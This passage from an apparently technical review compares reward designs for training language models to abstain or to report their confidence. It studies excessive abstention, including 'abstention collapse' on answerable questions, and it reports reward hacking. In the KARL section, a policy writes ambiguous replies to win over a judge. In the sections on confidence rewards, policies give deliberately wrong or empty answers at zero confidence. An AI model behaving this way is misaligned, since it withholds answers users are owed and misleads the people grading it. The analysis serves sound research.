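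Verifier errors can also move the threshold. Suppose the reward is +1 for an answer the verifier accepts, 0 for abstaining and -1 for an answer it rejects. If the verifier accepts only 40% of right answers, even a policy that is always right earns an average of 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2 per attempt, so it should abstain on everything. This may explain why, when Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple rule-based verifier, the policy got 3.6% of the CRAG questions wrong and none right, and abstained on the rest.

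### The best value depends on the model and task

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, compared several rewards for abstaining on two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They used four-option medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one -1. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

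| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| -0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches the formula's prediction. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never has a good reason to abstain when the threshold is 25%, and neither model abstained.

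The difference between the models probably comes from how much they know. Without the fifth option, Granite answered 47% correctly before training, so at a threshold of 50% it would earn more by always abstaining than by always answering. Qwen answered 67.5% correctly, which is above even the 65% threshold. A policy that can't yet tell its right answers from its wrong ones is likely to move towards always answering or always abstaining, whichever earns more. Jha and colleagues favour an abstention reward of -0.25 for Granite and +0.3 for Qwen.

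On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems with open answers, the starting policy mattered more than the reward. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of these problems before training, so GRPO almost never had an abstention to reinforce. After training with a reward of -0.25 for abstaining, Granite never abstained. When Jha and colleagues fine-tuned it before GRPO to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, the same reward led to it abstaining on 81% of the problems and solving 9%. They had to lower the reward to -0.75 to bring abstentions down to 12%.

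The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the jump in Granite's abstentions from 7% to 78% is far too large for that. It suggests that a small change in reward can greatly change a policy's behaviour, even to the point where it abstains on every question.

### When the question has no answer

"I don't know" can mean that the policy lacks the answer or that no answer exists. The policy must judge its own knowledge to recognise the first case, but it can often recognise the second just by reading the question carefully, as when a mathematics problem leaves out a necessary number.

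*TruthRL* prompts the model to reply "invalid question" if the question contains a false assumption and "I don't know" if the model is unsure. A reward can then treat the two replies separately, scoring "invalid question" as right or wrong like any other answer and keeping "I don't know" neutral.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, use "I don't know" only for questions without an answer and punish it elsewhere. Apart from a point for correct formatting, their rewards are:

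| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | (none exists) |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | -1 | 0.3, plus 0.7 for naming what is missing |

For a question that the policy knows to be answerable, the threshold formula gives (-1 - 0)/(1 - 0) = -1. Every probability is above -1, so guessing always has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know", even when the guess is almost certainly wrong. This reward suits training a model to detect faulty questions, but it would teach the model to guess when it lacks a fact.

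With the penalty, a question must be more likely to have no answer before the policy will abstain. Suppose the policy would solve the question half the time if it were answerable, and would correctly name the missing information 80% of the time if it weren't. Abstaining then earns more reward on average when the chance that the question has no answer is above 64%, compared with 37% without the penalty.

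Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. About 30% of the GRPO questions were altered, unanswerable mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They tested three penalties.

| Penalty for refusing an answerable question | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and named the gap |
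|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Without a penalty, the model refused more than a third of the answerable questions. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the excess refusals, and doubling it made little further difference. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2% when the training included unanswerable ones. When the training left them out, accuracy reached 67.5% and the model refused only 0.5% of the answerable questions. Liang and colleagues conclude from the first result that the training preserves performance on answerable questions, but learning to spot faulty questions lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with training on answerable questions alone.

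The reward for naming the gap contributed less than the supervised fine-tuning before it. The model refused and named the gap on 50.2% of the unanswerable questions without that reward, but on only 8.5% without the fine-tuning.

Reasoning models often notice that information is missing but carry on anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that such models identified the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The researchers trained four small models with a reward that penalizes the share of reasoning after that point. The models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions but lost three points of accuracy on the answerable ones. Rewarding only the right outcome also increased abstention and lowered accuracy by two points, so the main benefit of the penalty was shorter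 reasoning.

### Who should set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what happens after each outcome. Suppose a correct answer saves the user five minutes, and after an abstention the user looks the answer up as they would have anyway. If a wrong answer wastes an hour, the formula gives a threshold of 60/65, or 92%. If the user can spot and discard a wrong answer within a minute, it gives 1/6, or 17%. Abstaining can also have value. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining as the value of the fallback, such as passing the question to another system, so a better fallback justifies a higher threshold.

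A developer who trains one model for many uses can't know how bad a wrong answer or an "I don't know" would be in each of them. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that the ideal penalty in a benchmark depends on the problem, the application and the group of users. The people who deploy or use a model are therefore better placed to choose the threshold, if the model can follow it.

Stating the threshold in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough for small open models. Moon tested 12 versions of models with three to eight billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 points. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct,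 they barely took the threshold into account.

One solution is to train a separate model for each penalty, though this requires a training run for each one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) does this and reports that the separate models outperform a single model trained to adapt to different penalties.

He and colleagues trained a single model to follow a threshold given in the prompt. An earlier attempt used GRPO with a penalty of *t*/(1-*t*), but the model ignored *t*. They attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which removes the penalty's size from most groups, so they dropped that step. Penalties near *t* = 1 then became large enough to destabilise training, so they multiplied all three rewards by (1-*t*)^*b*, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and raised *b* from 0 to 1 during training.

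On eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge, Qwen3-4B-Base trained this way abstained on about 19% of questions at a 10% threshold and 49% at a 90% threshold. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues put the standard deviation back, the model again failed to adjust to the threshold, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

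The control was much weaker on facts the model lacked. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy on the questions it answered fell an average of 38 points short of the requested threshold, compared with 39 points after ordinary training with binary reward. The model abstained more, but the answers it still gave were nearly always wrong.

The decision to abstain can also be made outside the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained models only for accuracy and then used a probe to withhold answers that scored below an adjustable threshold. When they set the threshold so that the system answered as many questions as a model trained with TruthRL's reward, the error rate among its answers was 1.5 points lower on average, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. When they retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the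 share of questions it answered barely changed.

They also checked whether TruthRL had become unusually good at recognising what it didn't know. The original model had got 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong. An outside method that samples several answers from the original model and abstains when they disagree in meaning did about as well, at 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage over that method came from better answers, which training for accuracy alone can also provide.

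An outside threshold still has to suit the questions. Moon set one using TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, where a threshold of 75% scored worse than simply telling the model to answer or say "I abstain".

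## When models learn to abstain too much

A reward can favour a sensible mix of answers and abstentions and still train a policy to abstain on everything. Suppose 60% of the training questions are ones the policy always gets wrong, and it answers the other 40% correctly 80% of the time. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and -1 for an error.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
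| Answer everything | -0.36 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Answer only the questions it is usually right on | +0.24 |

The last policy is the best, but the model has to learn to tell the two kinds of question apart. Saying "I don't know" more often on every question doesn't require that skill, and it raises the average reward immediately. If the model ends up abstaining in every rollout, all rewards are equal and GRPO provides no reward signal for it to start answering again.

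### Groups without a correct answer

Under ternary reward, each abstention in the earlier group of two abstentions and six errors got an advantage of +1.73. A single abstention among seven errors would get +2.65, the same as a single correct answer gets under binary reward.

This is the right update for a question the policy can't answer, but it does harm if the policy also starts to abstain on questions it can answer. That can happen because the same weights produce both replies. Abstaining on answerable questions also leaves fewer correct rollouts to reinforce.

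In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how common these groups without a correct answer are. They sampled eight answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They excluded groups with only one kind of outcome, which have zero advantages, and groups with only correct and wrong answers, which contain no abstention to reinforce or discourage. Among the remaining groups, those with only wrong answers and abstentions far outnumbered those that also contained a correct answer.

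Gao and colleagues then trained Llama on Natural Questions with a ternary reward and three batch sizes (the number of questions per update). Accuracy fell early in training with all three. With the smallest batch, 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. They call this the "abstention trap".

### KARL

Gao and colleagues' method, also called KARL, uses each group of rollouts to estimate whether the policy can answer the question. It counts the question as solvable if at least one rollout is correct.

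| Group | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct rollout | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| No correct rollout | (none) | +1 | -1 |

The first row is ordinary binary reward. The second row doesn't reduce the push towards abstention, because GRPO's advantages are the same whichever two reward values are used.

KARL reduces excessive abstention by training in two stages. In the first, a random half of the questions use a plain binary reward, under which a group containing only errors and abstentions has no effect. The other half use the rewards in the table, so that the policy doesn't stop abstaining altogether. In the second stage, all questions use those rewards, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. Together, the stages make one pass through 19,200 questions from Natural Questions.

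These are the results on that data set's test questions, in percent.

| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| | Binary | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| | Ternary | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| | KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| | Binary | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| | Ternary | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| | KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

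Both models answered more questions correctly with KARL than with ternary reward, but far fewer than with binary reward. Further runs with Llama suggest that most of the gain over ternary reward came from using binary reward for some first-stage questions. Without it, Llama got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%, close to the result with ternary reward. When the whole first stage used binary reward, Llama stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Using binary reward for 75% of the first-stage questions led to fewer correct answers (39.3%) than using it for 50%. The larger share should have led to more correct answers, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

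The training data also has to include questions the policy can't answer. When Gao and colleagues trained on questions Llama already got right about 90% of the time, KARL produced almost no abstentions (0.5%), and 51.0% of the test answers were wrong.

Whether ternary reward made the models abstain too much depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Llama answered 13 percentage points more questions with KARL than with ternary reward, and judging by the net changes, about 60% of those extra answers were right. Under ternary reward, answering scores better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%, so these extra answers were worthwhile. Qwen answered 33.5 points more, but only about 43% of its extra answers were right, so by the same standard abstaining was better. KARL scores higher than ternary reward for both models on the reliability measure that Gao and colleagues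 use. But when wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones, Qwen scores 6.8 with ternary reward and 2.1 with KARL. Qwen's 83% abstention rate under ternary reward may therefore partly reflect how little it knows.

Llama's results on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, are clearer evidence of excessive caution. Ternary reward lowered its share of correct answers from 81.7% to 71.9% and its share of wrong answers from 18.0% to 10.0%, so more than half of the answers it withheld would have been right. With KARL, it got 80.0% right and 10.9% wrong.

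Some of the abstentions were also partial answers. When asked what type of database Library Literature and Information Science is, the model trained with ternary reward correctly described what the database indexes, then said it didn't know the specific type. This counted as an abstention because Gao and colleagues searched replies for phrases such as "I don't know" before using a judge model. They added this search because, when the judge sorted replies into all three outcomes, the policy learned to write ambiguous replies that might be judged correct and would otherwise count as uncertain.

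### Lucky guesses and rare successes

One correct rollout is weak evidence of knowledge, because repeated guessing often produces a correct answer. KARL would still treat the question as solvable and give an abstention the same reward as an error, which encourages guessing.

In the Rosenblatt example, the same thing happens if one of eight rollouts names Sugeno by luck. The two abstentions in that group get -0.38 under KARL, compared with +0.71 under ternary reward.

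KARL makes the opposite mistake when the policy knows an answer but produces it only once in a hundred attempts. If the policy attempts the question every time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. An abstention would get a reward of +1 in those groups and -1 in the other 8%. Since KARL makes only one pass through the data, the reward for abstaining depends on a single sampled group. Abstaining is reasonable for a policy that is right 1% of the time, but it makes the fact harder to recover. If the policy abstains on half of its rollouts, only 4% of groups contain the correct answer.

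The group size therefore sets a hidden threshold. If the policy always attempts the question, a group is more likely than not to contain a correct answer once the policy is right on more than 15.9% of attempts for groups of four, 8.3% for groups of eight and 4.2% for groups of 16. Larger groups should thus discourage abstention on more questions. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Llama's correct answers rose from 32.2% to 42.7% as the group size went from four to eight, but were 41.8% with groups of 16.

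### Adjusting the reward to the success rate

*TIAR* adjusts each abstention's advantage based on the share of attempts that were right, so a single lucky guess has less influence. It adds 1 - 2*p̂* to the advantage, where *p̂* is the number of correct rollouts divided by the total number of correct and wrong ones. The adjustment is +1 when every attempt is wrong, 0 when half are right and -1 when all are right.

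| Group (correct, abstained, wrong) | Abstention's advantage, ternary | After *TIAR*'s adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| 1, 2, 5 | +0.71 | +1.37 |
| 4, 2, 2 | -0.30 | -0.63 |

*TIAR* derives the adjustment as the loss avoided by abstaining, 1 - *p̂*, minus the gain forgone, *p̂*. This keeps the threshold at 50% but strengthens the push on either side of it. In groups without a correct answer, *TIAR* therefore pushes harder towards abstention, whereas KARL's first stage removes the push for half of the questions. The adjustment has no effect once every rollout is an abstention, because *p̂* is then undefined.

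Changing the advantage instead of the reward avoids reducing the advantage of correct rollouts. If abstentions in the Rosenblatt group had a reward of 1 - 2*p̂* = 0.67, the group's mean reward would rise and the correct rollout's advantage would fall from +2.12 to +1.54. *TIAR* tested this change to the reward and reported an average accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 67.1% for ternary reward.

The evidence that the adjustment helps is weak. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions from CRAG, with one run per setting, and tested them on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Their main measure, abstention F1, combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer. With Llama, *TIAR* beat ternary reward on 17 of 31 data sets, but if the two methods were equally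 good, *TIAR* would still win at least that many about a third of the time. The paper's summary claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but in its results for one data set per category, *TIAR* leads or ties for first in two categories with Llama and three with Qwen.

### Why a KL penalty may not prevent collapse

The KL penalty should pull a policy back if it drifts too far towards abstaining. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that this pull disappears as the policy approaches total abstention.

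Their model treats abstention as a switch. The policy answers with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(-*v*)), where *v* is the log-odds of answering. An attempt with a probability *q* of being right earns *m* = *q* - (1-*q*)*λ* on average, where *λ* is the penalty for an error, and an abstention earns 0. A small increase in *v* changes the expected reward by

*P*(1-*P*) × *m*,

and changes the KL penalty by

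*P*(1-*P*) × *β*(*v* - *v*₀),

where *β* is the KL coefficient and *v*₀ is the starting value of *v*. Both expressions contain *P*(1-*P*), which approaches zero as the policy stops answering.

The table shows both effects for a question that the policy would answer correctly 80% of the time, with *λ* = 1, *β* = 0.001 and a starting policy that answers 88% of the time.

| Probability of answering | Push towards answering, from the reward | Push towards answering, from the KL penalty |
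|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.063 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.054 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006 | 0.000009 |

When the model's chance of answering is 0.1%, the reward pushes it toward answering only about a hundredth as strongly as at the start of training, even though answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The push from the KL penalty is much weaker still.

This alone doesn't explain why a policy would stop answering questions it is good at, since the reward always favours answering them. Che and colleagues prove that if each question had its own switch, the policy would settle close to the right choice on each one. In their analysis, collapse needs three conditions:

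- Answering every question earns less than abstaining on every question.
- The switches for different questions depend on one shared signal with a limited range, plus a common offset, so lowering the offset makes the policy abstain more on all of them.
- Abstention is a separate action that the policy can take during training.

The first condition is common with hard questions. In *KARL*, Llama was right on only 41% of its attempts at Natural Questions before training, so it would probably lose points by attempting every question at a penalty of 1.

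If these conditions and some technical ones hold, the average reward is negative and rises towards zero roughly as -1/*t*, where *t* is training time. Once answers are rare, the shortfall from zero is roughly proportional to how often the policy answers. The push on the common offset is also proportional to the shortfall, so the shortfall shrinks at a rate proportional to its own square, which gives the 1/*t* decay. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it improve steadily while the policy stopped answering.

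The policy can recover from this collapse because it still answers a few questions and gradually learns from those answers which questions are worth answering. However, recovery can take far longer than a normal training run.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast the policy learns and can change the confidence threshold for answering. When answers are so rare that a group of eight contains at most one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and -2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for errors. The policy then learns to answer questions that it gets right more than half the time. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%, so GRPO would favour answering at 60% confidence even though abstaining has the higher expected reward.

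Some training methods discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample replacements. Che and colleagues show that this doesn't prevent collapse. For the same number of rollouts, the average push from the reward is unchanged, and the KL penalty has less influence because there are fewer updates.

### Collapse on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory by training all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed questions that the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. Each reply had to start with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could read the probability of answering directly. They subtracted a group average from each reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's scaling can't have caused the result.

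They measured the effect on 500 other questions that the model could usually answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten updates. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

In a control experiment, the KL penalty still applied to the difficult questions, but their reward had no effect on the weights. The median probability of answering stayed at almost 100% in all three runs. This is strong evidence that training on questions the model got wrong made it stop answering questions it could get right.

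A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten updates. Its chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 updates, then recovered to a median close to 100% and a mean of 65%. The late recovery fits the theory, but few developers would keep training a collapsed model for that long.

These experiments show that collapse can happen, but they don't establish how often it does. Che and colleagues built the mixture to meet their first condition and tested only one family of models. The models also had to choose between answering and abstaining at the first token, which made the two unusually distinct. The experiments didn't cover hedging, reasoning before choosing, or refusing in varied wordings, all of which ordinary models can do.

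One proposed fix is to remove abstention from training. The policy answers every question and reports its confidence, and once the model is in use, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Since every rollout contains an answer, the policy can't learn to abstain on every question.

### Why TruthRL kept most of its accuracy

Wei and colleagues used the same ternary reward in *TruthRL*, and accuracy fell much less. Both papers tested the same two models closed-book on Natural Questions. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

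| Model | Paper | Before training | After ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | *TruthRL* | 43.9 / 6.9 / 49.2 | 43.8 / 25.3 / 30.9 |
| | *KARL* | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *TruthRL* | 27.7 / 12.2 / 60.1 | 23.5 / 51.5 / 25.0 |
| | *KARL* | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |

The two papers differ most clearly in their training data. *TruthRL* trained its models on CRAG, so Natural Questions was unfamiliar to them, while *KARL* trained on Natural Questions. *KARL* also used 19,200 questions, whereas *TruthRL*'s training set had 656, according to *TIAR*. *KARL* had the policy answer directly in at most 64 tokens, but *TruthRL*'s rollouts appear to include reasoning, since *TruthRL* also tried rewarding reasoning quality. Before training, Qwen abstained much more often in *KARL* than in *TruthRL*, so GRPO had more abstentions to reinforce from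 the start.

The learning rate and the KL coefficient don't explain the gap, because *TIAR* reports taking both from *TruthRL*, and they match those in *KARL*. Batch size alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because in *TIAR*'own run with ternary reward, the model kept answering with batches of 64 questions and groups of eight, the same settings under which training collapsed completely in *KARL*.

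Che and colleagues offer three reasons why ternary reward can succeed despite their theory. One is that *TruthRL* and *TIAR* both use a penalty of 1, so GRPO's distortion of larger penalties doesn't affect them. That explains why the threshold stays at 50%, but *KARL*'s ternary reward has the same penalty and did much worse.

Another possibility is that answering everything doesn't lose points on the training data, especially if the model has documents to read. On CRAG's test questions, Llama started with 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong with documents, so answering gained slightly more points than it lost. Without documents, it started with 40.1% right and 44.5% wrong, a small net loss compared with the one on Natural Questions in *KARL*. However, test results are only a rough guide to the training data.

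They also warn that a rising reward may hide a collapse. That warning doesn't fit *TruthRL* well, because Llama still answered about three quarters of Natural Questions after training. Wei and colleagues also found that abstention rose in groups with only errors and abstentions and fell in groups that also had a correct answer, which suggests that the policy was learning to tell questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

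Reasoning before replying might have helped it do so, and a shorter training run might have ended before abstention spread. Both explanations are conjecture because none of these papers varied the training questions, the use of reasoning and the amount of training separately.

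## Rewarding stated confidence

To prevent collapse, Che and colleagues propose that the policy answer every question and state the probability that its answer is right, such as "Michio Sugeno, 30%". The reward depends on both the answer and the stated probability.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A policy is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 30% of the answers it gives with 30% confidence are correct. Calibration alone doesn't make the probabilities useful. A policy that gets 60% of questions right and always states 60% is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

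Researchers therefore report two measures. To calculate expected calibration error, they sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, so a policy that always states the same number scores 0.5.

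A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which the true probability gets the best score on average. One example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1-*q*)² + (1-*p*)*q*² = (*q*-*p*)² + *p*(1-*p*).

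Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. If the policy has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.57.

### Combining correctness with the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtract the Brier score. A correct answer therefore earns 1 - (1-*q*)², and a wrong one earns -*q*². The expected reward is

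*p* - (*q*-*p*)² - *p*(1-*p*) = *p*² - (*q*-*p*)².

When the stated confidence equals *p*, this is *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the best reply gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability.

The Brier score alone would favour deliberate errors because, with honest confidence, its expected value is *p*(1-*p*), which is zero for an answer certain to be wrong. The table compares three replies, each with honest confidence. Its last column replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which adds ln *q* for a correct answer and ln(1-*q*) for a wrong one.

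| Reply | Chance of being right | Minus the Brier score | Correctness minus the Brier score | Correctness plus the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 30% | -0.21 | 0.09 | -0.31 |
| Second-best guess | 10% | -0.09 | 0.01 | -0.23 |
| Deliberately wrong name | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always remove the problem. With the logarithmic score, a deliberate error earns more than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward for correctness from 1 to 5 lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward lowers it to zero. The Brier score has the same problem if it is weighted more heavily than correctness. At twice the weight, a deliberate error earns more than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right.

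Damani and colleagues showed this in a small prediction game where the policy could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, the policy did so almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier score, it made real predictions and got 34.4% right. The logarithmic score caused no such collapse on ordinary questions. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsafe rewards can lead to deliberate errors on some questions in practical data sets.

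Tan and colleagues also show how safe confidence rewards relate to rewards for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error -*t*/(1-*t*), where the threshold *t* is drawn at random with density 2(1-*t*), which favors low values. An answer counts as an abstention unless its stated confidence *q* is above *t*. On average, a correct answer then earns 1 - (1-*q*)² and a wrong one -*q*², as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. That reward is therefore an average of ternary rewards over all thresholds.

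### Results within and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. The policy reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. They used GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation.

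They tested the models on HotpotQA with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets, including TriviaQA, SimpleQA and mathematics problems. For one comparison, they trained a second copy of the model as a classifier to predict whether the binary-reward model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
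|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The confidence reward reduced accuracy little, if at all, since the margin of error on HotpotQA is about three points. The comparison with the binary-reward model is somewhat unfair, because that model was not trained to state its confidence. The classifier is a better comparison, and the confidence reward beat it on both measures, especially on AUROC for the other datasets.

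The advantage was smaller when they trained on mathematics. The confidence reward and the classifier had the same calibration error on mathematics problems (0.10), but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Prompting the binary-reward model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

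Averages can hide poor calibration on individual datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, both models got about 91% right. The binary-reward model almost always stated confidence between 85% and 100%, so its calibration error was 0.09. The other model's error was 0.30, and most of it must have been underconfidence, because a model that is right 91% of the time can be only slightly overconfident on average.

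Damani and colleagues also trained the binary-reward model further with the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this collapse by using PPO to train only the model's confidence rating, not its answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first answers a TriviaQA question. The answer then becomes part of the prompt, and the model rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The policy can't get a higher reward by choosing a worse answer, so the logarithmic score is safe to use. This score penalizes false certainty heavily, giving a wrong answer with 99% confidence a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score. The paper limits how close the confidence can get to 0 or 1, because the penalty could otherwise be infinite.

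The calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe trained on the model's hidden states had about the same calibration error and an AUROC of 0.82. The model therefore already encoded much of the information about whether its answers were correct, and training taught it to state that information.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, it barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

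Training only the confidence suits a model whose answers need no further training, but it may produce less informative confidence. Damani and colleagues applied the Brier score only to the analysis and confidence of their binary-reward model. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for joint training. But the two runs started from different models, which might explain the difference.

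### Comparing confidence across questions

A system that can tolerate only 5% errors needs to find a group in which at least 95% of the answers are correct. Good average calibration doesn't guarantee this if the policy states 90% confidence for thousands of answers of varying quality. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) therefore rewards each confidence according to how it compares with the confidences stated for other questions.

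1. Pool several hundred recent rollouts from different questions and sort them by stated confidence.
2. For each of seven error tolerances from 0% to 25%, find the confidence threshold that accepts the most answers without exceeding the tolerance.
3. Reward correct answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalize the reverse. The size of the reward or penalty is the squared distance from the threshold.

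With a threshold of 0.5, a correct answer with confidence 0.7 earns 0.04 and one with confidence 0.3 loses 0.04. Two further rewards encourage the policy to use many different confidence values. The total reward also includes rewards for correctness, format and the Brier score.

The table shows the share of questions that each model could answer with at most 5% errors. Both methods used Qwen2.5-7B.

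| Trained on | Tested on | *Beyond Binary Rewards* | Cross-question reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 4.9% | 15.9% |

Part of the gain comes from more finely graded confidence values. The model from *Beyond Binary Rewards* mostly states round values such as 0.8 and 0.9, which leaves few possible thresholds. If more than 5% of the answers at its highest value are wrong, no threshold can keep the error rate to 5%. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach kept the rewards for varied confidence but removed the cross-question reward, the share on mathematics was 16.3%. The rise to 42.4% with the cross-question reward is good evidence that comparing answers across questions also helps.

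These shares are probably higher than a real system would achieve, because the thresholds come from the test answers themselves. A real system has to choose its threshold before it knows which answers are right.

The cross-question reward can also encourage deliberate errors. With a threshold of 0.8, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.64, while a correct answer with full confidence earns only 0.04. Rodriguez and Rohrbach limit this by weighting correctness five times as heavily as the cross-question rewards combined. They warn that if the cross-question rewards have too much weight, a model can learn to give terrible answers with zero confidence.

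### When the policy almost never knows the answer

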